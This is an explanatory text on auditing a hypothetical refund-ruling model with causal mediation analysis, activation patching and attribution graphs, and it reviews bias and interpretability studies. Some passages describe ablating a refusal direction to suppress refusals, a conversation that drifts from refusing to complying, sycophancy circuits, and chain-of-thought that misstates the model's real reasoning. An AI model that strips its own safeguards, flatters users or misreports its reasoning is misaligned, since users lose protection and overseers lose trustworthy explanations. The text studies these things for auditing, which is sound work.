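To tell whether a refund model penalises spelling mistakes or corrects for them, the auditor has to trace the effect of the spelling through the model. Causal mediation analysis does this by separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the method general definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. The aspirin may also affect the disease, so the drug can act both directly and through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. In a language model, an edit to the letter corresponds to the drug, and an internal component or direction to the aspirin.

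### Copying credibility between two letters

Suppose an auditor has found a direction in the refund model that seems to track how believable a letter is, and has labelled it "credibility". The ruling score is the model's probability of granting the refund. In this invented example, it is 0.80 for a well-spelled letter and 0.20 for a misspelled copy. Let Y(a, b) be the score when the model reads letter a but its credibility reading comes from letter b. Pearl's definitions then become:

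- total effect = Y(misspelled, misspelled) − Y(clean, clean)
- natural direct effect = Y(misspelled, clean) − Y(clean, clean)
- natural indirect effect = Y(clean, misspelled) − Y(clean, clean)

The total effect is the change in the score when the mistakes appear. The direct effect is the change when the letter has mistakes but credibility keeps the value it had for the clean letter. The indirect effect is the change when the letter stays clean but credibility takes the value the mistakes would have given it. Pearl calls the direct and indirect effects "natural" because the mediator, credibility, takes a value it would have had under one of the two conditions, rather than one the investigator chose.

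With patients, nobody can observe both conditions in the same person at the same time. A model can read both letters, and the auditor can then combine the two runs by *activation patching*, the kind of swap that Reblitz-Richardson made between matched requests:

1. Run the model on the clean letter and record the credibility reading. The score is 0.80.
2. Do the same with the misspelled letter. The score is 0.20.
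3. Run the clean letter again with the credibility reading from step 2. The score is 0.35.
4. Run the misspelled letter again with the credibility reading from step 1. The score is 0.65.

The total effect is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. The indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45, and the direct effect is 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15. Three-quarters of the penalty for misspelling therefore passes through credibility. If the model grants refunds above 0.5, the change in credibility alone would make it refuse the clean letter (0.35), but the direct effect alone would not make it refuse the misspelled one (0.65).

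Misspelled words often split into more pieces than correct ones, so word positions in the two letters may not line up. The auditor can avoid this by patching at the last position, just before the ruling. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, repeat the patching at each layer to find where a sensitive attribute affects a prediction.

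Patching can also distinguish a penalty from a correction. Suppose a model scores the clean letter and the misspelled letter at 0.80 each. Copying its misspelling reading from the misspelled letter's run into the clean letter's run raises the score to 0.90. Holding that reading at its clean value in the misspelled letter's run lowers the score to 0.70. The direct effect of the misspellings is therefore −0.10, and the indirect effect through the reading is +0.10, which shows that this model corrects for the mistakes.

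### When the two effects do not add up

In the first example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. They may not if the mediator's effect depends on what else has changed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug that works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help, the direct effect is zero, because the drug fails without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero, because aspirin fails without the drug. The total effect is not zero, because a patient given the drug also takes aspirin and recovers.

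The table shows three invented refund models. All three score the clean letter 0.80 and the misspelled letter 0.20, so the total effect is −0.60 in each.

| Model | Clean letter, misspelled credibility | Misspelled letter, clean credibility | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two penalties | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Penalises mainly when both signs are bad | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
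| Penalises heavily when either sign is bad | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −1.10 |

The interaction is the total effect minus the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and it is 0, −0.45 and +0.50 for the three models. An auditor who ignores it can misjudge the route. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which looks for gender bias in models that read images, defines the direct effect as the total minus the indirect effect. For the second refund model, this definition would give a direct effect of −0.55 instead of −0.10, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that credibility hardly mattered.

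The direction of copying matters for the same reason. In the second model, inserting low credibility into the clean letter's run lowers the score by only 0.05, but restoring normal credibility in the misspelled letter's run raises it by 0.50. In the third, insertion lowers the score by 0.55 and restoration raises it by only 0.05. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often treat the two measurements as the same. It reserves "natural indirect effect" for restoration and calls insertion, which is Pearl's version, the "pure" indirect effect. An auditor who compares studies therefore needs to check which one each study measured.

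They also derive what determines the size of the interaction:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change that the edit makes to the mediator's output, δ_B is the change it makes to everything that bypasses the mediator, and H describes how the score curves as both change. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the score responds linearly to both. The two measures therefore tend to agree more when the paired prompts differ very little, which is another reason to use minimal pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each measure, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the paired prompts differed by one singular or plural word. The correlation fell as low as 0.10 for a larger model on a task with less similar prompts.

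### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this method for language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using sentences such as "The nurse said that". The smallest standard version gave "he" a 3.1% chance of coming next and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they ran the model on the nurse sentence with that neuron's value taken from the man sentence.

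A large total effect here can occur without bias, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. A model that was equally likely to use either pronoun for the nurse, but still had a ratio of 13.1 for the man, would have a total effect of 12.1. A small total effect is ambiguous too. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) used the same measure to compare models before and after two debiasing methods, which reduced the total effect from 2.9 to 2.0 and 1.9. Training a model to detect toxic comments, with no debiasing, reduced it to 0.12. That model may have become less biased, or worse at following "the woman" with "she".

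A second experiment by Vig and colleagues is closer to the auditor's question because it changes a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. The prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model could continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" shifted probability towards the farmer. The average total effect was 0.25 in the small model and 1.05 in the largest. These averages exclude the examples with negative effects and the weakest quarter of those with positive effects. With all the examples included, the averages were 0.12 and 0.66.

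The bias was concentrated in a small share of the attention heads and neurons. In the small model, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and most of the important heads were in the middle layers. One head attended to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words after it, and a third to the other candidate. In the profession sentences, 4% of the neurons were enough to reproduce the effect of all of them.

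For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. This surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is far from linear. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute it to the two prompts differing by only one pronoun, which keeps the interaction small.

Neurons seemed to behave differently. In the small model, their separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3, a gap that Vig and colleagues call synergy. Some of it may come from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. An auditor who measures refund scores on a different scale could find a different amount of interaction in the same model.

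### Expertise scores and hiring decisions

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a mediator that ought to matter, how competent a model takes a person to be. They first assumed a causal graph, a diagram of what may influence what, for a user who asks a work question and gives some personal details. The graph treats the user's profession, education and age group (adult or child) as relevant to their expertise, and race, gender and income as irrelevant. All of these details could affect an expertise score inside the model, which could then affect the reading level of its answer.

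Fuentes and Mueller found the expertise direction by writing sentences in the voice of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and of novices, then subtracting the average activation for the novices from the average for the experts. A user's expertise score is how far the model's activation at the end of their personal details lies along this direction. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on 100 questions for each of 20 occupations, with five answers to each question. Naming a relevant profession raised the score for nearly all occupations, so the direction does track something like expertise.

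They then steered the models by adding multiples of the expertise direction to their activations. Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama, and steering away lowered it. In a second task, adapted from Karvonen and Marks's, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job from 111 résumés, again with names varied by race and gender. The table shows the hiring rates.

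| Model | Steered towards novice | Not steered | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

These results show that the expertise direction can affect hiring decisions, but not that it normally does. Fuentes and Mueller steered at five or ten times the average difference between expert and novice sentences, which may far exceed any difference between real candidates. In Llama, the rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than the accepted ones. A second direction, derived from relevant and irrelevant résumés, raised Llama's hiring rate from 2.7% to 100%. But they had used 20 prompts from the same collection of résumés to choose the layer and position where this direction most affected the answer, so a strong effect is less surprising.

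The paper's main conclusion is that the models' internal scores reveal demographic biases that their outputs don't. The evidence is strongest for income, where both the expertise scores and the reading levels differed between users who reported high and low incomes. But because this difference also appears in the outputs, it doesn't support the claim that the internal scores reveal a hidden bias.

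That claim depends on the results for race and gender. According to the main text, Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while reading levels hardly changed with race or gender. But the caption of the figure showing both measures reports no significant differences between race and gender groups, without limiting this to reading levels. An appendix reports significant differences within particular occupations. Testing 20 occupations separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant difference per comparison by chance, so these results need confirming.

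The hiring experiment has a similar inconsistency. According to the main text, the internal signals differ across demographic groups but hiring rates do not, while the appendix reports no significant differences in either. Gemma-2-2B's average expertise scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07, and its hiring rates from 46.9% to 50.5%. Each group's hiring rate had a margin of error of about 9 points, so the experiment couldn't rule out a small hiring bias. Since every group had the same résumés, comparing the decisions on each résumé under different names would have been a more sensitive test.

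Even clear differences would not have shown that demographics affect the output through the expertise score. Fuentes and Mueller tested whether demographics change the score and whether changing the score alters the output, but they never measured this indirect effect. They could do so by copying the score from a high-income user's run into a low-income user's run and measuring how much the reading level rises. If the reading level hardly changes, income affects the answer by another route.

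### A remote address

Whether the route is acceptable depends on what the model infers from the cue. Suppose a customer sends a refund request by post from a remote island. The address is relevant if it explains why a letter posted on time arrived late, but irrelevant if the model uses it to guess that the customer is poor and then trusts them less. The address is then a proxy for wealth, as college membership apparently was for race in Karvonen and Marks's résumés.

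In an invented example, the model scores a letter 0.50 with a city address and 0.60 with an island address, so it seems to favour islanders slightly. The auditor copies readings from the island letter's run into the city letter's run, one at a time. Copying only the expected postal delay raises the city letter's score by 0.25, to 0.75, and copying only the estimate of wealth lowers it by 0.15, to 0.35. The model therefore lowers islanders' scores for seeming poor, but its larger allowance for slow post hides this in the total.

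Each of these figures is a *path-specific effect*, the effect of a change that travels along some routes but not others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a general way to calculate one. The calculation starts from the address and goes through the variables in causal order. It passes on the new address's effects along the chosen routes and the old address's effects along all the others, then finds the resulting decision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that the ordinary indirect effect isn't enough because it can combine effects that have a fair explanation with effects that amount to discrimination.

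In a well-known case, the University of California, Berkeley rejected female applicants more often than male applicants overall, but women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, treats an effect of gender through the choice of department as fair. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes a standard under which a sensitive attribute may affect a decision only through a "resolving variable", such as department choice. In the refund example, the resolving variable would be postal delay. The mathematics can't identify these variables, and in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) the investigator assumes which routes are unfair.

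An irrelevant cue can improperly affect a ruling even when it acts through a relevant consideration. Severity matters under the refund rule, but if spelling mistakes make the model read the same illness as milder, the customer loses out for an irrelevant reason. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) makes the corresponding point about statistical models, that once an unfair influence has entered a variable, everything that depends on that variable carries some of it. Fuentes and Mueller's graph has the same structure, because expertise is a proper reason to hire somebody but gender is not a proper reason to rate their expertise lower.

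### Choosing where to patch

An auditor can find a large indirect effect without learning anything about the route. Replacing all the activations in an early layer has the same effect on the output as swapping the letters, so the indirect effect equals the total effect. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched activations between prompts that made the same request in wording associated with women or with men. Patching the first eight layers had the strongest effects, which the paper presents as evidence that the bias operates there. But early activations still closely reflect the wording of the prompt, so we would expect patching them to have a large effect wherever the bias arises.

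Patching too close to the output causes the opposite problem. A direction in the last layer might only separate "grant" from "refuse", so copying it from one letter to the other would transfer the ruling however the model had reached it. The most informative mediators lie between these extremes and respond to something the auditor can name.

Even then, the direction's label may be wrong. Fuentes and Mueller found that their expertise direction was similar to directions for adaptability and collaboration, and steering Llama along either of those raised its hiring rate to 100%. The direction they labelled expertise may partly represent a general impression of a good candidate. An auditor who has labelled a direction "credibility" should check that it also responds when the letter contradicts itself about dates but the spelling stays the same.

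### Backup routes and mixed signals

When another component can do the same work, patching a component may have no effect even if it is on the causal route. Anderson and colleagues therefore can't conclude from a lack of effect, as they do, that a component is off the route. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured how far the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. Inserting one attention head's normal output into a run on an altered sentence raised this margin by 2.58, more than any other head. Replacing the same head's output in a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29. Another head had an effect of 0.05 in the normal model but 0.31 after the researchers disabled the main heads that copy names.

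Patching more components can have a smaller effect. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads thought to perform the task lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When only the 26 were replaced, the other heads pushed the model towards the wrong name. An auditor who finds no effect from patching credibility alone should therefore patch it together with other likely mediators, such as a direction for carelessness. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) extends mediation analysis to sets of components, though the number of possible sets soon becomes too large to test them all.

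Patching also mixes states that may never occur together. When the auditor puts the misspelled letter's credibility reading into the clean letter's run, the later layers receive signs of careful writing along with an unusually low credibility reading. As with erasure, the ruling could change because the activations are unnatural. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* therefore presents its results as measures of sensitivity to replacement and does not claim to have identified the model's natural causal pathways.

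The auditor can test for this with controls like those in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which patched demographic identities between survey respondents in a language model. One control replaces an activation with itself, which should change nothing. Others use activations from unrelated identities, or shuffle the numbers in the right activation so that it keeps its size but loses its structure. For the refund model, the auditor could copy the credibility reading from another well-spelled letter with an equally good excuse. If that also lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.35, the auditor can't attribute the −0.45 to spelling.

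## Can one borderline ruling be traced from the facts to the verdict?

Patching tests one route at a time, and the auditor has to suspect that route first. An attribution graph maps many routes at once for a single input, from the words of a letter through the model's features to the ruling. If the method worked perfectly, an auditor could find out why the model refused the customer with flu, including reasons nobody had thought to test.

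Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), used it to trace refusal and other behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found evidence that training had built a general feature for harmful requests out of features for particular kinds of harm. In a refund model, the equivalent would be features for particular obstacles, such as illness or fire, feeding a general feature for good excuses.

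### Building the graph

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the activation at each position separately. An MLP is hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a separate network trained to predict the MLP's output from the same input. Only a few of its many features are active at once, which makes it easier to work out what each one responds to.

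The transcoder never imitates the MLP exactly. For each letter, the method adds the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction to the graph as an *error node*. With these errors included, the substitute gives the same output as the real model on that letter. But an error node has no label and nothing leads into it, so the calculation it stands for remains unexplained.

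The method also holds fixed how much each attention head takes from each earlier word. One feature's direct effect on a later one is then a simple multiplication:

edge = activity of the source feature × effective weight

The effective weight is how much one unit of activity in the source adds to the target. In an invented graph of the flu letter, a feature for flu has an activity of 3 and an effective weight of 0.6 on a feature for good excuses, so its edge is 1.8. A feature for lateness has an activity of 2 and an effective weight of −0.4 on the same target, so its edge is −0.8. Together, the two edges give the good-excuse feature an activity of 1.

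Before choosing a word, the model gives every possible word a score called a logit. The margin is the logit for "grant" minus the logit for "refuse", so the model grants the refund if the margin is positive. If the good-excuse feature has a weight of 0.5 on the margin, the path from flu contributes 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the path from lateness contributes −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4.

Real graphs are far larger. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, traced a 14-turn conversation in Qwen2.5-7B. They used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, at four layers, and kept the graph small by describing each turn as a whole instead of each word. It still had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning it to the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the output left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. They then followed the largest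 edges back from the output by hand and grouped features with similar meanings.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the real model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. The standard example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers tracing it by hand found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off a group of neurons labelled as about capital cities, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. We would expect both results if the model recalls the state and then its capital.

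### Two graphs for the same excuse

Suppose an auditor traces the flu letter in a clean and a misspelled version and finds these contributions to the margin (all invented):

| Path | Clean letter | Misspelled letter |
|---|---|---|
| Flu → good excuse | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Lateness → good excuse | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Spelling → careless customer | 0 | −0.9 |
| Error nodes | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Margin | +0.7 (grant) | −0.2 (refuse) |

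The path from spelling accounts for the whole difference between the rulings. This counts against the refusal whether or not flu was a reasonable excuse. To confirm the path's role, the auditor would switch off the careless-customer feature while the real model reads the misspelled letter, and check that the model now grants the refund. Switching off an equally active but unrelated feature should not lead it to grant the refund.

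A missing path can also count against a ruling. Suppose the model grants a refund and gives the customer's illness as its reason, but the graph contains almost no path from the words about flu and a strong one from the customer's remark about shopping there for ten years. The ruling is permissible, but the illness doesn't seem to have produced it. A missing path is weaker evidence than a strong path from spelling, because the influence of the illness might run through error nodes or through paths that the auditor pruned. So the auditor should also remove the illness from the letter. If the model still grants the refund, the graph was probably right.

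Error nodes can also hide the effect of spelling. Suppose there were no path from spelling, but the error nodes' contribution fell from +0.2 in the clean letter to −0.7 in the misspelled one. The margin would again fall from +0.7 to −0.2, but the auditor would know only that the misspellings had lowered it, not how.

Holding attention fixed also hides any influence that works by changing attention. Spelling mistakes, for example, might make the attention heads take less information from the sentence about flu. If the flu path shrank from +0.9 to 0 as a result, the margin would again be −0.2, but the graph would contain no path from spelling. An auditor who had traced only the misspelled letter would conclude that the model gives flu no weight. Comparing the two graphs would show that spelling had weakened the flu path, but not how.

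The comparison also depends on matching features between graphs. If each graph is labeled separately, the same feature might be labeled "careless writing" in one and "informal tone" in the other. The auditor should match features by their identity in the transcoder before comparing their labels.

### What researchers have traced so far

None of the studies discussed here traced a ruling under a vague rule. The closest ones concern refusals, flattery and the use of written instructions.

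*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. A model may rightly refuse to give instructions for self-harm, but refusing to engage with someone who is only describing their distress can leave that person without support. For part of the study, the researchers built graphs for 20 responses that missed signs of risk or distress (six from Gemma-2-2B, seven from Llama-3.2-1B and seven from Qwen2.5-1.5B). They traced up to ten distinctive words in each response, merged the graphs, and had GPT-5-mini sort the most important features into about 20 concepts for each model.

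In Gemma, features for hedging and disclaimers appeared in five of the six responses, alongside features for distress and danger. Llama's graphs had prominent features for apologies and online forum formatting, while depression and safety were connected only weakly or indirectly to the output. In Qwen's graphs, concepts about suicide risk were only weakly linked to the concept behind supportive phrases such as "you're not alone". These models may have represented the danger but produced a generic reply anyway.

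Goel and colleagues call their graphs descriptive and don't claim that these paths caused the responses. They had no graphs of attentive responses for comparison, so the same patterns might appear in those too. For matched disclosures, they suggest comparing the graphs of refused and engaged responses, then intervening on the concepts that differ. This is similar to the refund comparison above.

The Qwen result is the least certain because no transcoders were available for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the researchers traced its responses through another model, Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B's first choice matched the word they were trying to explain in only 38 of 70 graphs, compared with 80 of 95 for Gemma and Llama. An auditor whose refund model has no transcoders would face the same problem, and a graph from a similar model would be only indirect evidence.

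The same study's interventions give stronger evidence about refusal. The researchers found a direction that separates ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, using no examples about suicide or self-harm, and removed it from Phi-4-mini. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many the model had refused, explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%. Removing a random direction reduced them only to 17.2%. The model therefore seems to refuse some people in distress by the same route as it refuses harmful requests. But blocking an improper route to refusal doesn't guarantee good responses. After the researchers removed the harmful-request direction, the share of responses with at least one flagged risk, such as overlooking distress or giving inaccurate information, rose from 44.7% to 71.4%.

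In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) looked for circuits in Qwen2.5-7B. A circuit is a subset of the connections between a model's components that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. Each of their circuits covers many prompts, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt.

For refusal, they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful prompts and then restored the normal values of selected connections. Restoring 699 of 260,956 connections recovered 98.8% of the lost reading along the refusal direction. They also tested a set of 3,000 connections by counting refusals. The model normally refused 94% of 64 harmful prompts, but only 6% after they removed the direction. It refused 95% when only the 3,000 connections kept their normal values, and 20% when only those connections lost them.

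Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was much harder to localise. The researchers could make the model less sycophantic by steering it along a direction measured in its responses, and 2,998 connections carried almost all of that effect. But when they instructed the model to be sycophantic or not, its reading along this direction explained less than a third of the change in behaviour. The largest circuit they traced back to the input had 14,656 connections and recovered only 77% of the reading. So the circuit that carries the effect of steering may not be the one that normally produces the behaviour. A ruling on a reasonable excuse might depend on a compact circuit, as refusal does, or on a diffuse one, as sycophancy does.

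### Which instruction did the model use?

A refund model usually receives its rule in a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Der and colleagues tested whether graphs can show which part of a system prompt matters for a given question. They used a prompt of twelve paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of those instructions. For each question, they calculated the target paragraph's share of the system prompt's total contribution, then compared it with the paragraph's share for a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader. The table gives five of the results.

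| Question | Target instruction | Share with neutral request | Rise in share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the model's name? | Its identity | 20.2% | 1.8 |
| User feels hopeless | Give a crisis number | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| What is 347 × 28? | Show working in maths | 6.2% | 0.8 |
| Request for a pasta recipe | Decline cooking questions | 9.1% | 0.5 |
| Which fish live near coral reefs? | Expertise in marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 |

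The target's share rose for all eight questions. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. But the rises were small. The share for the instruction to decline cooking questions went from 9.1% to 9.6% when the user asked for a recipe. The identity paragraph's share was about 20% even when nobody had asked about identity, so a large share doesn't show that an instruction governed the answer. Der and colleagues also report only the target paragraph's share, so we can't tell whether another paragraph's share rose more.

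An auditor could use the same method to check whether the refund rule contributes more when a customer asks for a late refund than when they ask about opening hours. This might reveal that a model decides refund requests without using the rule at all, but it would not show how the model interpreted "reasonable".

### Who names the features?

People can understand a graph only through its labels, and a wrong label can reverse an auditor's conclusion about the model. If the feature labelled "careless customer" actually responds to customers who admit that they ignored the deadline, a path from it to "refuse" is proper.

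Arora and colleagues scored labels for groups of neurons by how well a model could predict each group's behaviour from them. One language model wrote labels describing which words activate a group and which outputs the group makes more or less likely. Another model call made the prediction, and the score was its correlation with the group's actual behaviour. For eight groups in the Dallas circuit, the automated input labels averaged 0.774 and a human expert's averaged 0.779. For output labels, the averages were 0.812 for the automated labels and 0.648 for the expert's.

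The comparison favours the automated labels, because the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts for each group. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so its predictions may have been better because the descriptions were in its own wording. A label can also predict well on average and still be wrong in the cases an auditor cares about. If most misspelled letters in a collection are also late, a label about lateness would predict a spelling feature fairly well. The auditor should test the label on minimal pairs in which only the spelling changes.

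The choice of features can also change the explanation. In the 14-turn conversation that Der and colleagues traced, the model went from refusing requests to complying and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Using features for whole turns, they traced the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for topics such as nuclear weapons. Using features for individual words, they traced it back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", a data format. They prefer the explanation about safety rules because it is coherent, but a coherent explanation can still be wrong, and they present no intervention on this path that would decide between the two.

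### Do the stated reasons match the trace?

A model's written reasons are much easier to obtain than a graph, but they may not describe how the model reached its ruling. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described carrying the one. Its graph instead showed one set of paths estimating the rough size of the sum and another calculating the last digit. In the résumé study by Karvonen and Marks, the reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even where changing the name changed the decision.

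In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such mismatches automatically in Llama-3.1-8B. For each sentence of the model's reasoning, their method selects a few important words and traces a small graph for them. It then compares the sequence of graphs with the model's representations of the sentences. The larger the discrepancy, the more likely the method is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful, meaning that the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

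The method was tested on reasoning about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It matched the labels 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the subject. A language model that only read the reasoning matched them 53% to 74% of the time, and a common test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changes matched them 46% to 72% of the time.

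The graphs therefore seem to add some information, but these figures measure agreement with annotators, who looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as an argument built to justify an answer already chosen. The annotators might notice nothing wrong if a refund model penalised misspellings and then wrote a sensible paragraph about the length of the delay. The method also learns from the annotators' labels, and it transferred poorly between mathematics and most of the other subjects, so an auditor would probably need labelled examples of reasoning about refunds.

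Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. If the model writes that it refused because the customer had three healthy weeks in which to write, the auditor can look for a path from that fact to the ruling, then change three weeks to three days and see whether the ruling changes.

Reasoning also makes the graph harder to use. If the model writes "so the excuse was not reasonable" and then "refuse", a graph for the last word may lead mainly back to that sentence. The auditor would then have to trace the earlier words where the model reached that conclusion, each of which needs its own graph. Spelling mistakes could influence any of these words.

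### Small margins

Borderline rulings are especially hard to trace because the margin is often small. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces why models choose a wrong word over a right one on standard tests of mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as agents. Its method needs no transcoders. It traces the difference between the two words' logits, just as the refund example traces the margin between "grant" and "refuse". Using the difference removes anything that affects both logits equally.

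They kept only cases in which the difference was above 1, meaning the wrong word was at least 2.7 times as likely as the right one. They did this partly because running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift the difference by up to about 0.5. This requirement and several others left usable pairs in only 17% to 41% of the failures they collected.

A model that grants a refund with 60% probability and refuses it with 40% has a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Tan and colleagues would have excluded this case, along with both versions of the flu letter, whose margins were +0.7 and −0.2. At such margins, a change in numerical precision might reverse the ruling, and there may be nothing in the letter that explains the reversal.

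Pruning causes a similar problem. If hundreds of weak paths add up to +5.2 in favour of granting a refund and −4.8 against, the margin is +0.4. The total influence is 10, so pruning a fifth of it removes paths worth 2, five times the margin. The remaining graph could contain every strong path and still omit the weak ones that decided the ruling. Goel and colleagues found that influence can be spread this thinly. In two of the seven Llama responses, no feature met their importance threshold for labelling.

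Even when a path is easy to find, its calculated strength is only an estimate. Der and colleagues tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations by nudging the source feature and measuring the change in the target. The target almost always moved in the predicted direction, but the size of the change matched the prediction less well in longer conversations. An error of 0.3 in a path's strength is enough to change the explanation of a ruling with a margin of 0.2, though it hardly matters when the margin is 5.

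An auditor may therefore learn more by starting with a letter about a long hospital stay, where the margin is large. A spelling penalty of 0.9 would not change that ruling, but its path might stand out in the graph, and the auditor could switch it off and measure how far the margin rises. The auditor would then switch off the same path in many borderline letters and count how many refusals become grants.

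## Who decides which features are relevant?

Suppose an auditor switches off a path that starts from spelling, and the system then grants refunds it had refused. The spelling penalty counts as a fault because the refund rule gives spelling no weight. If the path had started from the customer's apology, the auditor would first have to decide whether apologies matter. Every test so far depends on a judgement like this. The *relevance list* is the auditor's statement, made before testing, of which properties are relevant, irrelevant or contested. When a rule is vague, people may disagree about the list as much as they disagree about the rulings.

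### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

The legal scholar Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own. Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982), sets out the argument before criticising it:

1. No two people are alike in every respect. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the principle applies to nobody.
2. Any two people are alike in some respect. If "alike" means alike in some respect, the principle demands the same treatment for everybody.
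3. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally, and we need a standard for treating people to tell us which respects those are.
4. Once we have the standard, we can apply it to each person separately. Those who are alike under it will get the same treatment, so the principle of equality adds nothing.

Westen concluded that we should stop arguing in terms of equality, because it is redundant and leads people into mistakes. On his view, an auditor who finds that a surname changed a refund ruling has simply found a misapplied rule. The comparison with the other letter may have helped reveal the mistake, but it doesn't make the ruling wrong.

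Chemerinsky, in *In Defense of Equality* (1983), replied that Westen had shown only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Kent Greenawalt's reply, from the same year, is more useful to an auditor because it concerns a case that the standard doesn't settle. In his example, identical twins with identical backgrounds are equally to blame for burglaries they each committed, and it is unclear whether they deserve probation or prison. One has already received probation, but the judge sentencing the other thinks prison is right for both. Greenawalt argued that this judge still has a reason to choose probation, because the first twin got it.

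Two customers who had the same flu and wrote equally late are in this situation. If the rule permits either ruling, a model can apply it correctly to each letter and still grant one refund and refuse the other. Step 4 of Westen's argument fails here, because applying the standard to each person separately no longer guarantees the same treatment. A defender of Westen could call "follow your earlier decisions" just another standard, but applying it requires comparing cases, which Westen thought we could do without. Peters agrees in *Equality Revisited* (1997) that "equals are entitled to equal treatment" is a tautology, but he similarly separates it from the claim that one person's treatment is itself a reason for treating an equal the same way.

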